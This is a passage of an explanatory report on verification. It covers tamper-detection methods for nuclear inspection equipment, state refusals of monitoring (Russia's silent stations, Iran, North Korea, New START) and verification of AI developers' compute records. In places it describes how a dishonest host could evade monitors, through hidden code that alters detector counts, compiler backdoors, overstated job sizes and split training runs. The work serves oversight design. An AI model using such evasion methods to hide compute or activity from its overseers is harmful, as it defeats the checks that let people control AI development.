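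Marleau (2015), in *Authentication Issues in Zero Knowledge Protocols*, objects that the host still owns the loaded counts, the measurement and the result, so the inspector may have no way to know whether a relevant measurement took place. A host could load every detector with 1,000 counts and make it insensitive to neutrons, and the random pairing would not reveal this. Marleau asks whether the inspector could supply an object that ought to fail, which would expose such detectors.

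Marleau, a physicist at Sandia, also developed a rival method called CONFIDANTE that lets the monitor control the detector throughout. A single detector sits inside a rotating cylinder, with the object under inspection on one side and a trusted warhead on the other. The pattern of openings on one half of the cylinder is the inverse of the pattern on the other half, so whenever the cylinder blocks radiation from part of one object, it admits radiation from the matching part of the other. If the objects are identical, the detector's count rate stays constant as the cylinder turns. The host has loaded no secrets into the detector, so the monitor can follow the data in real time and perhaps take the measurement itself.

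Sandia researchers tested the idea at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory with two identical hemispheres of plutonium dioxide. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the Trust Barrier in Nuclear Weapons Verification Measurements* (2017) reports that the count rate stayed constant, and that two different objects did not cancel each other out. These were simple shapes, and the researchers knew beforehand which ones matched. With real warheads, a slight misalignment could reveal outlines, so Marleau suggests reducing the data to a single number that nobody can convert back into an image. Both methods also depend on a reference warhead that the parties accept as genuine, because two identical fakes would cancel out too.

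### Testing a returned device with random settings

Vavrek and colleagues looked for tampering by testing the whole instrument at once. In their method, differential fuzz testing, the inspector runs the device through a secret sequence of random settings before handing it over, then repeats the sequence when the host returns it and compares the results. In principle this can reveal a change in any part of the system, including parts that a check of the main program's code would miss.

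They tried it on a gamma detector connected to a small computer, with a weak caesium-137 source. Each sequence had 100 measurements of 30 seconds, with random changes to the detector's electronic settings. Radioactive decay is random, so the results differ even when nobody has touched the device. For each pair of spectra, the researchers compared the counts *p* and *p′* in each of 1,024 energy channels:

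score = average over all channels of (*p* − *p′*)² / (*p* + *p′*)

A channel with 100 counts in one run and 120 in the other contributes 400/220, or about 1.8. If the two spectra differ only by chance, the average is close to 1.

In one scenario, the host removes 10% of the nuclear material from a weapon that inspectors will measure between 2 and 3 p.m. on a Friday. Hidden code duplicates 10% of the detector's counts during that hour, so the weapon appears complete. But the inspector sets the computer's clock at random, along with other settings, for a retest with an intact source. Whenever the clock falls in that hour, the code adds counts even though no material is missing. Of the 100 scores, 38 passed the alarm threshold of 2 with the altered software, and none did without it. The 38 is close to the third expected when clock times are spread over three hours.

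The other scenario used code that added or removed counts to bring the total close to an expected value. The random settings changed the total, which exposed the code, and 70 of the 100 scores were above the threshold. This time the researchers had to set the threshold at 4, probably because the detector had drifted between runs. Even so, the unaltered system produced one unusually high score, which may have been a false alarm caused by starting the detector.

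The researchers chose both attacks themselves and ran each pair of sequences in the same place within a few hours. A more careful host could write code that acts only when it detects plutonium or weapons-grade uranium, so a caesium source would never trigger it. Inspectors could test with those materials, but that would make the operation harder. The method also doesn't suit information barriers well, since a result of one to six bits leaves little to compare. And if the host refuses to return a device that has measured a warhead, the inspector has to test it beforehand and hope that nothing changes later.

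### Choosing among identical copies

Random selection lets the monitor take apart a copy of the measuring device without touching the one that records secrets. *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, describes a host that presents several supposedly identical copies. The monitor picks one for the measurement and takes others home to examine. The host can certify all the copies beforehand, so it can accept whichever one the monitor picks.

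Suppose the host delivers ten devices, and the monitor randomly picks one to use and four others to examine destructively. If the host has altered *k* of the ten, the monitor has a *k*/10 chance of using an altered one. The host escapes detection only if all four examined devices are unaltered. If two devices are altered and the monitor uses one of them, the other has a 5/9 chance of being among the five left unexamined. The host therefore succeeds with probability 2/10 × 5/9, or about 11%.

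| Devices altered | Altered device used undetected | Host caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 11% | 67% |
| 3 | 8% | 83% |
| 4 | 5% | 93% |

Altering two devices gives the host its best chance of success. In the remaining 22% of cases, the monitor uses a clean device and the altered ones go unnoticed among the spares. A host that worries about being caught would still prefer to alter just one, because altering a second adds about one percentage point to its chance of success and 27 points to its chance of exposure.

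These figures assume that the choice is random and that the devices stay as they were when the monitor chose them. The monitor therefore needs an unbroken record, called continuity of knowledge, showing that nothing relevant has changed in either the device in use or those on their way to its laboratory. Hauck and colleagues also warn that a host could swap a device during a fire alarm, or use time pressure and awkward storage to steer inspectors towards the one that is easiest to reach. They recommend sealing devices as soon as inspectors choose them, and mention dice as a way to choose. Inspectors could also pick the whole group first and decide later which device to use and which to examine.

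### Can an examiner find every alteration?

The calculation also assumes that the monitor's laboratory will recognise an altered device. MacArthur and colleagues hold that hardware and software can be completely reverse engineered with enough time and access. That is plausible for a circuit board with a few simple parts, but much less so for a modern chip.

Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons from functional ones. An exact comparison checks a program bit by bit against a trusted copy and leaves little doubt. But a copy can be trusted only after someone shows that it does everything in the agreed requirements and nothing else. This takes functional comparisons, which Brotz expects to leave some doubt even when they find no difference. In many cases the tools for them are still a research topic or don't exist.

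Testing a device can't rule out hidden functions. If one responds only to a particular 64-bit input, a tester who tries a billion inputs a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Examining the chip may not reveal the function either. Research on hardware trojans, which are hidden changes to a chip's circuits, has shown that some alterations leave the visible wiring unchanged, so photographs of the chip would still match its design.

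Software has a similar problem. Kouzes and Fuller recommend that the monitor read the source code, rebuild the program with the same tools, and compare the result with the installed program. But the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, can insert a hidden function that is not in the source code. The rebuilt program would then contain the same function, so the two would match. Vavrek and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have the compiler as well, and regard such checks as necessary but not sufficient.

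The host's best strategy in the ten-device example changes if an examination can miss an alteration. The table assumes that each examination of an altered device has the same chance of detecting the alteration, independent of the other examinations.

| Chance of finding an alteration | Host's best number to alter | Altered device used undetected | Host caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 | 11% | 67% |
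| 50% | 4 | 18% | 62% |
| 10% | 10 | 66% | 34% |

The examinations may not be independent, though. If the laboratory's methods can't detect a change, the laboratory will miss it in all four devices, and examining more devices won't help.

The usual response is to simplify the device so that the inspector has less to examine. Designers try to shrink what computer scientists call the trusted computing base, the smallest set of hardware and software that a party must trust. Kouzes and Fuller would accept an older, slower processor for the sake of simplicity. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, weigh the cost of different kinds of processor against the unneeded functions that each contains. Vavrek and colleagues cite work by Kütt and Glaser on vintage electronics. Such electronics have another advantage, because a manufacturer decades ago is unlikely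 to have planned for a future treaty. But simple equipment limits what the parties can measure, and Brotz expects new kinds of verification to need more complex devices.

### How much confidence is enough?

Kouzes and Fuller grade equipment on a scale from 0 to 4, adapted from an international standard for computer security. Level 0 means nobody has done enough to justify any confidence. Level 1, the minimum for monitoring equipment, means independent testers have confirmed that the security functions work as specified. Level 3 is preferred, and level 4 is the highest that is economically possible. The grades measure how thoroughly people have designed and checked a device, not how likely it is to be clean.

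Brotz proposes measuring how well the checks work. One organisation would prepare some faithful versions of a design and some with added or missing functions, and another would try to tell them apart. The results would show how often a method accepts a faithful version and how often it rejects an altered one, but they would cover only the kinds of alteration that the first organisation thought of.

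Combining the results of several checks is harder still. Hauck and colleagues say that overall confidence depends on the product of the confidence in each element. If a conclusion requires five separate things to be sound, and the inspector is 90% sure of each, the inspector can be only 59% sure of the conclusion. Overlapping protections raise confidence, because a host that wants to open a sealed box in view of a camera has to defeat both the seal and the camera.

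Repeating a measurement reduces only random error. Suppose a test passes 95% of genuine warheads and 10% of fakes. If the parties run it three times and accept the majority result, they pass over 99% of genuine warheads and under 3% of fakes. But a hidden switch in the device would produce the same false result all three times.

The level to aim for also depends on what the monitor believes about the host. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) models a monitor that doesn't know whether its partner will comply anyway, violate the treaty anyway, or violate it unless deterred. It shows where to set the threshold for declaring a violation, and includes cases in which it is best not to verify at all. A very sensitive threshold catches more cheating but produces more false accusations, which can damage an agreement with an honest partner. States still have to negotiate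 the choice. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (VCDNP, 2026), on a workshop for states, lists the balance between confidence and intrusiveness among the questions negotiators have to consider.

Researchers also start from different assumptions about the host. MacArthur and colleagues consider only the case where both parties are committed to the agreement, and they expect reciprocity to restrain a host that will soon be the inspector. Vavrek and colleagues assume a host with the resources of a state, a motive to cheat and time alone with the equipment, and they expect it to defeat most seals, locks and passwords undetected. Against such a host, New START's sealed containers would have offered little protection, and random selection would fail if the host could swap the device after it was chosen.

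## What have states done when they no longer wanted to be monitored?

Inspectors can test a device for tampering only if the host still lets them near it. Russia, Iran and North Korea have each stopped data from leaving the country or kept inspectors out. Sometimes they announced this, and in one case the explanation was a network fault. The cases also differ in how much the monitor could learn by other means and whether anyone could later fill the gap in the record.

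### Russian monitoring stations after the Nyonoksa explosion

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a military test site near the village of Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed at least five employees of Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation. Rosatom said only that the accident involved "isotopic power sources". *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) describes how analysts at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used satellite images and ship movements to identify a test of a nuclear-powered cruise missile. Rofer (2020) writes that the accident seems to have happened while a crew was lifting the missile's reactor from the seabed.

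Russia's defence ministry had carried out the test. It also ran the country's seven radionuclide stations in the International Monitoring System, according to Meduza's *Russian officials have openly acknowledged the country's August 8 nuclear blast* (2019). The two stations nearest the explosion, Dubna and Kirov, stopped sending data about 48 hours later, and others farther east had stopped by 13 August. The operators of Dubna and Kirov told the CTBTO that the stations had "communication and network issues".

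Reports differ on whether four or five stations fell silent, but the total must be at least five. DW names Dubna, Kirov, Bilibino, Zalesovo and Peleduy, and Webb's figures also give five, since only two of the seven stations were transmitting on 13 August. A news agency report in The Fiji Times lists four, leaving out Peleduy, and Meduza lists four, leaving out Bilibino. On 20 August Lassina Zerbo, the head of the CTBTO, announced that two stations were sending data again, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists identifies them as Peleduy and Bilibino, so both must have been silent.

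The physicist Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress calculated that five stations were extraordinarily unlikely to stop transmitting independently within days of each other, and even less likely to do so just after a nearby radiological accident (reported in Pollack 2019, *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures*).

A rough calculation with invented failure rates shows why. Suppose each of the seven stations has a probability *p* of starting an outage in a given five-day period, and that the outages are independent. There are 21 ways to choose five stations from seven, so the probability that at least five fail is

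21*p*⁵(1 − *p*)² + 7*p*⁶(1 − *p*) + *p*⁷

If each station breaks down twice a year on average, *p* is about 2.7% and the answer is about one in 3.5 million. Even if each breaks down ten times a year, the answer is about one in 1,700.

The calculation is weak because it assumes that the stations failed independently. Russia attributed the outages to a network fault, and a single fault in a shared link could silence five stations at once, so the calculation doesn't count against that explanation. The pattern of the outages is some evidence against it. The outages came in two groups several days apart, and Zerbo said that their timing matched the spread of particles from the explosion. The two stations that kept transmitting, Ussuriysk and Kamchatka, were away from the cloud's path. If a fault hit five of the seven stations at random, it would spare those two 1 time in 21. This is suggestive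 but far from conclusive, especially as people noticed the pattern only afterwards.

On 20 August the deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said instead that sending data was "strictly voluntary for any country" and that the CTBTO's mandate did not cover the development of weapons. His argument about the treaty had some basis. It is not in force, because several states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it, so the CTBTO runs the network provisionally and cannot compel a signatory to transmit. But Russia's facility agreement commits it to sending the data. Zerbo had publicly connected the outages with the explosion, but when the first stations returned he praised Russia's cooperation.

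The monitor still had other evidence of the explosion. The Barents Observer's *Russia's Nuclear Monitors 'Went Silent' Following Rocket Explosion* reports that four international stations had detected an event coinciding with it. Russia's own weather service later listed the radioactive isotopes it had found in nearby Severodvinsk, including strontium-91 and barium-140. As Pollack explains, these confirmed that nuclear fission had taken place, which ruled out a simple battery powered by radioactive decay. The isotopes revealed little else about the engine. Detailed measurements from the silent stations might have revealed more, which would explain why Russia withheld them after admitting the accident.

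The Peleduy and Bilibino stations sent their missing data after they came back online. How complete that data is depends on what the staff did during the outage. If they kept measuring filters and only the transmission stopped, the record could be complete. If they switched off the air pump, nobody can now sample the air from that period. If they kept the filters but measured them ten days late, almost all the strontium-91, which has a half-life of about ten hours, would have decayed, but 58% of the barium-140 would remain. Signatures on the late data couldn't show which filters the staff had measured.

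Dubna and Kirov were still silent on 20 August. Russia suffered no formal penalty.

### Iran's recordings, cameras and uranium

The IAEA has monitored Iran under two sets of rules. A safeguards agreement, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires, obliges Iran to account for its nuclear material. The 2015 nuclear deal added other measures, including cameras in the workshops that made parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The agency owned and sealed the cameras, but they were in Iranian buildings.

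The United States left the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018 and restored its sanctions. Iran's parliament responded with a law to end the extra monitoring Iran had accepted under the deal, and in February 2021 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) agreed to a compromise. The cameras would keep running, but Iran would hold the recordings, handing them over if the United States lifted the sanctions and erasing them otherwise. From September 2021, IAEA technicians could service the cameras and replace full memory cards, but the cards stayed in Iran, sealed by both sides.

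The seals could reveal tampering with a camera's memory card, but they couldn't protect the card from destruction or ensure that the IAEA received it. In June 2021, an attack that Iran blamed on Israel damaged a centrifuge workshop at Karaj and destroyed one of the four cameras there. Iran took down all four and never produced the recordings from the destroyed camera. The agency couldn't tell whether the attack had destroyed those recordings too.

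In June 2022 the agency's board criticised Iran for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Iran responded by removing 27 cameras and other equipment used to monitor the 2015 deal, but left about 40 cameras that its safeguards agreement required. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, warned that after three or four weeks the agency would be unable to reconstruct the record. The agency later concluded that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's centrifuges and their main parts, its heavy water and its uranium ore concentrate.

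Even if Iran had then released all the stored recordings, they would have covered nothing after June 2022. The agency could count the centrifuges that Iran showed it, but it couldn't tell whether Iran had made others and put them elsewhere. It could still account for the uranium. Until June 2025 its inspectors were in Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*.

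On 12 June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Israel attacked the next day. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the agency's report of 13 November 2026, gives the order of events. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided at the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons. Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July, and the last inspectors left two days later. The agency replied that a state may not suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

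Some access returned after Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo in September 2025 on a procedure for resuming inspections. By November, inspectors had visited many of the undamaged facilities (IAEA, 2025). Then the board passed another resolution, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. In February 2026 Iran wrote to the agency that normal safeguards were "legally untenable and materially impracticable" (quoted by PBS). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again at the end of that month. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that would have required Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under the agency's supervision, but Donald Trump declared the memorandum finished three weeks later.

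Iran's stated reason is the threat of further attack. Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) describes a letter in which Iran refused to discuss inspections while Trump was threatening its nuclear facilities. Iran also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its programme and demanded that the agency keep its findings confidential. Two governments had bombed sites that the agency was monitoring, and an inspector's report on where the uranium is now would be useful to anyone planning another strike. The argument also suits a state that may have something to hide. The agency calls the situation unprecedented.

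The agency's knowledge of the stockpile comes mostly from its calculations before the war, which put it at 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% and 8,599.6 kilograms at lower levels. Weapons-grade uranium is about 90% enriched. The 60% material contains about 265 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235, and the agency treats 25 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb, which is consistent with Grossi's estimate of up to ten bombs. Since the war the agency has relied on satellite pictures. They show regular vehicle traffic at the entrances to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material, but not what the vehicles carried. Iran also announced a new enrichment plant at Isfahan just before the attacks, and the agency doesn't know exactly where it is.

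The agency's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, so by November 2026 it had missed about seventeen. It reported that it could not rule out a diversion of nuclear material, which is different from finding evidence of one. If inspectors return and find all 440.9 kilograms, the missed checks will matter much less. If they find only 400, Iran could say that bombs had buried or scattered the rest, and the agency might never be able to disprove it.

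In September 2026 the board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years according to *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* (Hürriyet Daily News). The referral did not reopen the sites. At the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

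### North Korea's seals and cameras

North Korea went further than Iran and left the treaty that required the inspections. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, it had frozen its plutonium programme at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors lived near the site, and the agency's seals and cameras covered a small reactor, a plant for extracting plutonium, and a storage pond with about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The rods held roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for several bombs.

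In October 2002 American officials said that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium. The United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries. In December North Korea announced that it needed the reactor for electricity and asked the agency to remove its monitoring equipment. When the agency proposed talks instead, North Korean staff began cutting the seals and disabling the cameras on 21 December. They also broke the seals on the spent fuel, although those rods could not be used to generate power. North Korea then ordered the inspectors out, and they left on 31 December.

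Ten days later, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state must give three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that one day was enough because it had suspended its 1993 notice a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect. Other states have never settled whether this was valid.

The seals let the agency know within hours that North Korea had broken the freeze, and the agency already knew how many rods were in the pond. Satellites could later show steam rising from the reactor's cooling tower. But nobody outside the country could follow the plutonium once it left the pond, so estimates of North Korea's stock have had wide margins ever since. Part of the earlier record was already unrecoverable, because in 1994 North Korea had unloaded the reactor without letting inspectors set aside selected rods that might have shown how much plutonium it had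 made in previous years.

The agency's board referred the case to the Security Council in February 2003. North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006. The following year, after a new agreement, it shut down the reactor and readmitted inspectors. In April 2009 the Security Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and North Korea ended its cooperation within a day. The inspectors removed their seals, switched off their cameras and left that week. North Korea carried out a second nuclear test in May.

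The second expulsion showed how much satellites can miss. In November 2010 North Korea took visiting American scientists to a hall at Yongbyon's fuel plant that it said held about 2,000 centrifuges. No government had publicly identified the hall, although intelligence agencies had studied Yongbyon for decades and inspectors had been there until the previous year.

### New START's suspension and expiry

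New START placed no permanent sensors on missile bases. Each side declared its forces, notified the other when it moved a weapon, and admitted inspectors with portable equipment. NPR's *For the first time in decades* (2026) reports more than 25,000 notifications over the treaty's lifetime.

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted them. In August 2022 Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt from inspection, saying that Western sanctions prevented its own inspectors from travelling to the United States on equal terms. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine. Ukraine had attacked Russian bomber bases, and Putin said that the West had helped and that it was absurd to let American inspectors into those bases. Like Iran, he argued that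 an inspection could serve as reconnaissance for the next attack.

The treaty allowed a state to withdraw with three months' notice but had no clause on suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension legally invalid. The United States then stopped sending Russia its own data and notifications. Each side was both host and monitor, so Russia also lost information about American forces.

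Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said they were keeping to the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Satellites could check part of this claim, since silos, submarines and bomber bases are large and hard to hide. But they can't see inside a missile's nose cone, so a state could have added one warhead to each of 100 missiles without satellite images revealing it. The US State Department later judged that Russia had not gone far above the warhead limit, but might have exceeded it by a small number. Trump called the treaty "grossly violated", a much stronger claim than that assessment supports.

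New START expired on 5 February 2026, ending its obligation not to interfere with the other side's satellites. However, TRT World's *Nuclear treaty that kept world peace just expired* (2026) points out that the United States and Russia can still rely on satellites and other intelligence.

Nobody can now determine how many warheads each missile carried between 2020 and 2026. This gap matters less than the one in Iran, because missing enriched uranium is still dangerous years later, while a limit on deployed warheads applies to the number in place on a given day. Inspectors under a new treaty could count the warheads again.

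Since New START expired, the two governments have offered assurances but no inspections. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that no dialogue was under way and that the Russian government saw no point in making new proposals. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from a Russian state outlet, reports that the presidents of Russia, China and the United States agreed in Shenzhen in November 2026 on the need to reduce nuclear risks.

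### Monitoring that continued

These four cases are not a fair sample, because failed monitoring makes news. Even Iran has kept one major site open, the Bushehr nuclear power station. In September and October 2026, while Iran refused access everywhere else, IAEA inspectors carried out their usual checks there. They verified the nuclear material and the design of the plant's units, and prepared to verify spent fuel before the operators move it to a new dry store in 2027. Grossi thanked Iran's atomic energy organisation for helping to provide monitoring equipment at the plant.

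Iran seems to have treated Bushehr differently from the bombed enrichment plants because it risked less by admitting inspectors there. The agency had the same legal rights at all of these sites, so the law doesn't explain the difference. Bushehr's running reactor uses Russian fuel enriched to only 4.5%, the power station is undamaged, and its location is well known. Inspectors learn little there that would help an attacker, but they also learn nothing about the 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

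Russia's monitoring stations are a second example. In November 2023 Russia withdrew its ratification of the test-ban treaty, pointing out that the United States had never ratified it, but said it would keep running its stations. It had seven radionuclide stations in 2019, when it was building another at Norilsk, and eight by April 2026. By staying in the network, Russia keeps its access to data from every other country's stations. This is evidence that a host can value a monitoring arrangement through years of hostility, though it doesn't show whether nearby stations would keep sending data after another accident like the one at Nyonoksa.

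### The cases compared

| | Russia, 2019 | Iran, from 2021 | North Korea, 2002 and 2009 | New START, 2020–2026 | Bushehr, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who ran the sensors** | Host's defence ministry | IAEA, on Iranian sites; Iran held some recordings | IAEA, on North Korean sites | Visiting inspectors; each side also had satellites | IAEA, on an Iranian site |
| **What the host did** | Five stations stopped transmitting | Kept recordings, removed cameras, then refused access | Broke seals, disabled cameras, expelled inspectors twice | Exempted its sites, then suspended participation | Admitted inspectors |
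| **Reason given** | Network fault; then "voluntary" | Sanctions; later, military attack | Need for electricity; later, UN condemnation | Sanctions, Ukraine, attacks on bases | None needed |
| **What the monitor still knew** | That a nuclear accident had happened, and some isotopes | The pre-war stockpile; activity visible from space | The number of fuel rods; reactor activity | Missiles and bombers, but not warheads per missile | The plant's nuclear material and design |
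| **What was lost for good** | Possibly short-lived isotopes and unsampled air | The record of centrifuge production; 17 months of uranium checks so far | The path of the plutonium | Warhead loadings during the gap | Nothing known |
| **What followed** | Data began to return; no penalty | Referral to the Security Council; most sites still closed | Nuclear tests in 2006 and 2009 | Expiry without a successor | Further checks planned |

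## How can a developer's own records of compute use be checked?

An AI developer's log of what its chips have done is weaker evidence than the memory cards that Iran kept under seal. Those cards held footage from the IAEA's own cameras, whereas the developer both writes and keeps its log. Before relying on the log, a monitor has to establish that it is accurate, that the work it declares is within the rules, that the declared data centres did no other work, and that the developer has no secret data centres.

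Baker and colleagues divide this check into four subgoals. For declared work, the monitor confirms that each model and its outputs came from the process the host describes, and that the models, data and code have the properties the rules require, such as a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities. For undeclared work, the monitor accounts for all use of known data centres and checks that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

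Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification to meet these subgoals:

1. Security features built into AI chips would log traces of what each chip does.
2. Network taps would intercept the data that chips exchange, so that the monitor could compare it with the declared work.
3. Analog sensors such as power meters would help estimate how much work the chips did in total, while physically secured computers reran samples of the declared jobs.
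4. Whistleblower programmes would encourage staff to report violations confidentially.
5. Interviews with staff might expose inconsistencies in the host's account.
6. Intelligence agencies would gather their own evidence from informants, hacking and intercepted communications.

Baker and colleagues think that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance alone, and that several together would cover each other's weaknesses. If each of the six layers had a 50% chance of missing a violation and the layers were independent, the chance that all six would miss it would be 1 in 64. But the layers are unlikely to be fully independent. For example, whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on a staff member revealing the violation, so a small, loyal team could defeat both.

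The chip features, taps and sensors are further from being usable. Baker and colleagues expect that hosts could get around them until researchers make substantial progress on a long list of problems. Harack (2025) is more optimistic that workable approaches exist, and argues in *Verification for International AI Governance* that investing now would reduce the cost and security risk of later agreements. For now, a monitor has the developer's records, the people who made them, and whatever its own government can find out.

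### Shavit's design for training runs

Many of these ideas appear in Shavit's 2023 design. Because it is hard for a host to prove directly that it has not trained a forbidden model, the design has the host prove what its chips did instead. Inspectors can then look for activity that no declared run explains.

The design relies on three sets of records. Each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a hash of the model weights held in the chip's memory. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. The countries that make the chips track who owns each chip, so that a developer can't secretly stockpile them.

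An inspector picks chips at random and reads the hashes they have stored of the model weights in their memory. For each hash, the developer has to produce a transcript of a training run that would have put matching weights in that chip's memory at the recorded time. The two sides then securely rerun parts of the training together to check that the transcript leads to those weights. They must also establish that no other valid transcript leads to them, because otherwise the developer could present a forbidden run as a permitted one.

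Occasional snapshots are enough because weights carry the effects of all earlier training. Once inspectors have a genuine transcript, they can check more than the amount of compute. Shavit's examples include whether the training data contained code for exploiting security flaws, and how much of the training used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results.

Snapshots reveal much less about inference, because inference leaves the weights unchanged. A chip that spent a month answering customers' questions could hold the same hashes as one that spent it generating training data for the next model. This limitation matters for later plans that limit how much compute a company uses for research of any kind, though it was not a flaw in Shavit's 2023 design, which covers only training.

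Older chips were a more immediate problem because developers already had hundreds of thousands of them, many without the necessary security features, and governments might be unable to modify or even find them. The system would not cover a training run small enough to fit on those chips.

Later work has kept much of the design. Baker and colleagues still want declared jobs that can be rerun and checks for hidden stocks of chips, but they treat the chip's own log as only one of six layers, partly because taps and sensors could be added to existing chips. They also extend the rules from training to large-scale deployment. The most detailed recent plan for AI companies, described below, starts with no special hardware.

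### A month's accounts for 10,000 chips

A monitor can use transcripts to understand the work that a developer declares, and compute accounting to look for work that it doesn't. In the earlier example, 10,000 H100 chips supplied 7.2 million chip-hours in thirty days, and the monitor could confirm most of that total outright. Suppose instead that the monitor can check the size of each declared job only to within 3%, and can't check whether chips that the host reports as idle really were.

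| Entry in the host's log | Chip-hours | Most that a hidden run could take |
|---|---|---|
| Training run on 6,000 chips for 25 days | 3,600,000 | 108,000 |
| Inference on 3,000 chips for 30 days | 2,160,000 | 64,800 |
| Small experiments | 900,000 | 27,000 |
| Idle: spares, repairs, gaps between jobs | 504,000 | 504,000 |
| No entry | 36,000 | 36,000 |
| **Total** | **7,200,000** | **739,800** |

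Only 0.5% of the chip-hours have no entry in the log, but a dishonest host could still have gained 739,800 chip-hours, or about 10% of the total, by using all the idle time and overstating every job by 3%. The monitor has to add these errors up because a dishonest host can make them all go in the same direction, whereas honest errors of 3% would partly cancel out over many jobs.

If the chips run at 40% of full speed, the 739,800 leftover chip-hours yield about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, enough to train GPT-3 three times. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 69 million chip-hours, which would take nearly eight years to accumulate at the same rate. The accounts are therefore good evidence against a hidden run of that size in this data centre, but not against one the size of GPT-3.

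The same percentages would be much less reassuring for a host with a million chips. The leftovers would come to 74 million chip-hours a month, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP. To rule out such a run over a whole year, the monitor would have to account for more than 99% of the chip-hours. This is a worst case, because a large training run needs many closely connected chips at the same time, and leftovers scattered between other jobs are hard to use for one. They are easier to use for small experiments or generating data.

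Idle time is the largest item in the last column and may be the easiest to reduce, because a chip doing heavy computation draws far more power than an idle one. If the monitor could use power readings to confirm 90% of the reported idle time, the maximum compute available for a hidden run would fall to about 286,000 chip-hours.

Checking the declared jobs to within 3% would be harder. The monitor may know how many operations a job needed, but it also has to know how quickly the chips could have performed them. Suppose the host says its big training run used the chips at 30% of full speed, when they actually reached 40%. The run would have needed 2.7 million chip-hours instead of 3.6 million, leaving 900,000 free. That is more than all the other leftovers combined. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best speed a given job could reach as an unsolved research problem. They also discuss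 jobs that repeat operations, which makes it harder to determine how much compute a job needed.

Totals also don't show how jobs are related. A developer could split a large training run into several that each fall below a limit, which Seferis and Fist call compute structuring in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*. Their detection method relies on what a cloud provider could realistically observe about its customers. This is promising where a developer rents its chips, because the provider has separate records, but a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to keep them. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* also expresses doubt that checking only aggregate figures, such as a model's total training FLOP or the split between training and inference, would be enough.

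The monitor must decide how much unexplained compute use to accept, and no calculation can settle this. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* compares the question to the 1963 test-ban talks, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept. The article also warns that each increase in assurance may expose valuable information. A monitor could infer much about a developer's research plans from a complete log of its jobs.

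### Dean and Larsen's disclosures

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) sets out a plan for applying compute accounting to AI companies. The aim is "pacing", or deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. Companies would move compute from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research, and would regularly publish figures that an outside auditor had verified.

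Each company would first log all its computing in a database. An entry for a research job would list its owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and the data. It would also link to any jobs or AI agents that the job started, and to any agent that started it. An entry for a customer's request would list the account, the model, the amount of text processed, and whether the exchange was later used in training. The company would also keep the text of the exchange, unless it had agreed not to retain the customer's data.

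These links between jobs help when a developer splits a large job into small ones, because an auditor can follow the chain of small jobs back to its source. The links matter more as AI agents do more of the research, since a short request to an internal model might look trivial in the log but launch thousands of experiments.

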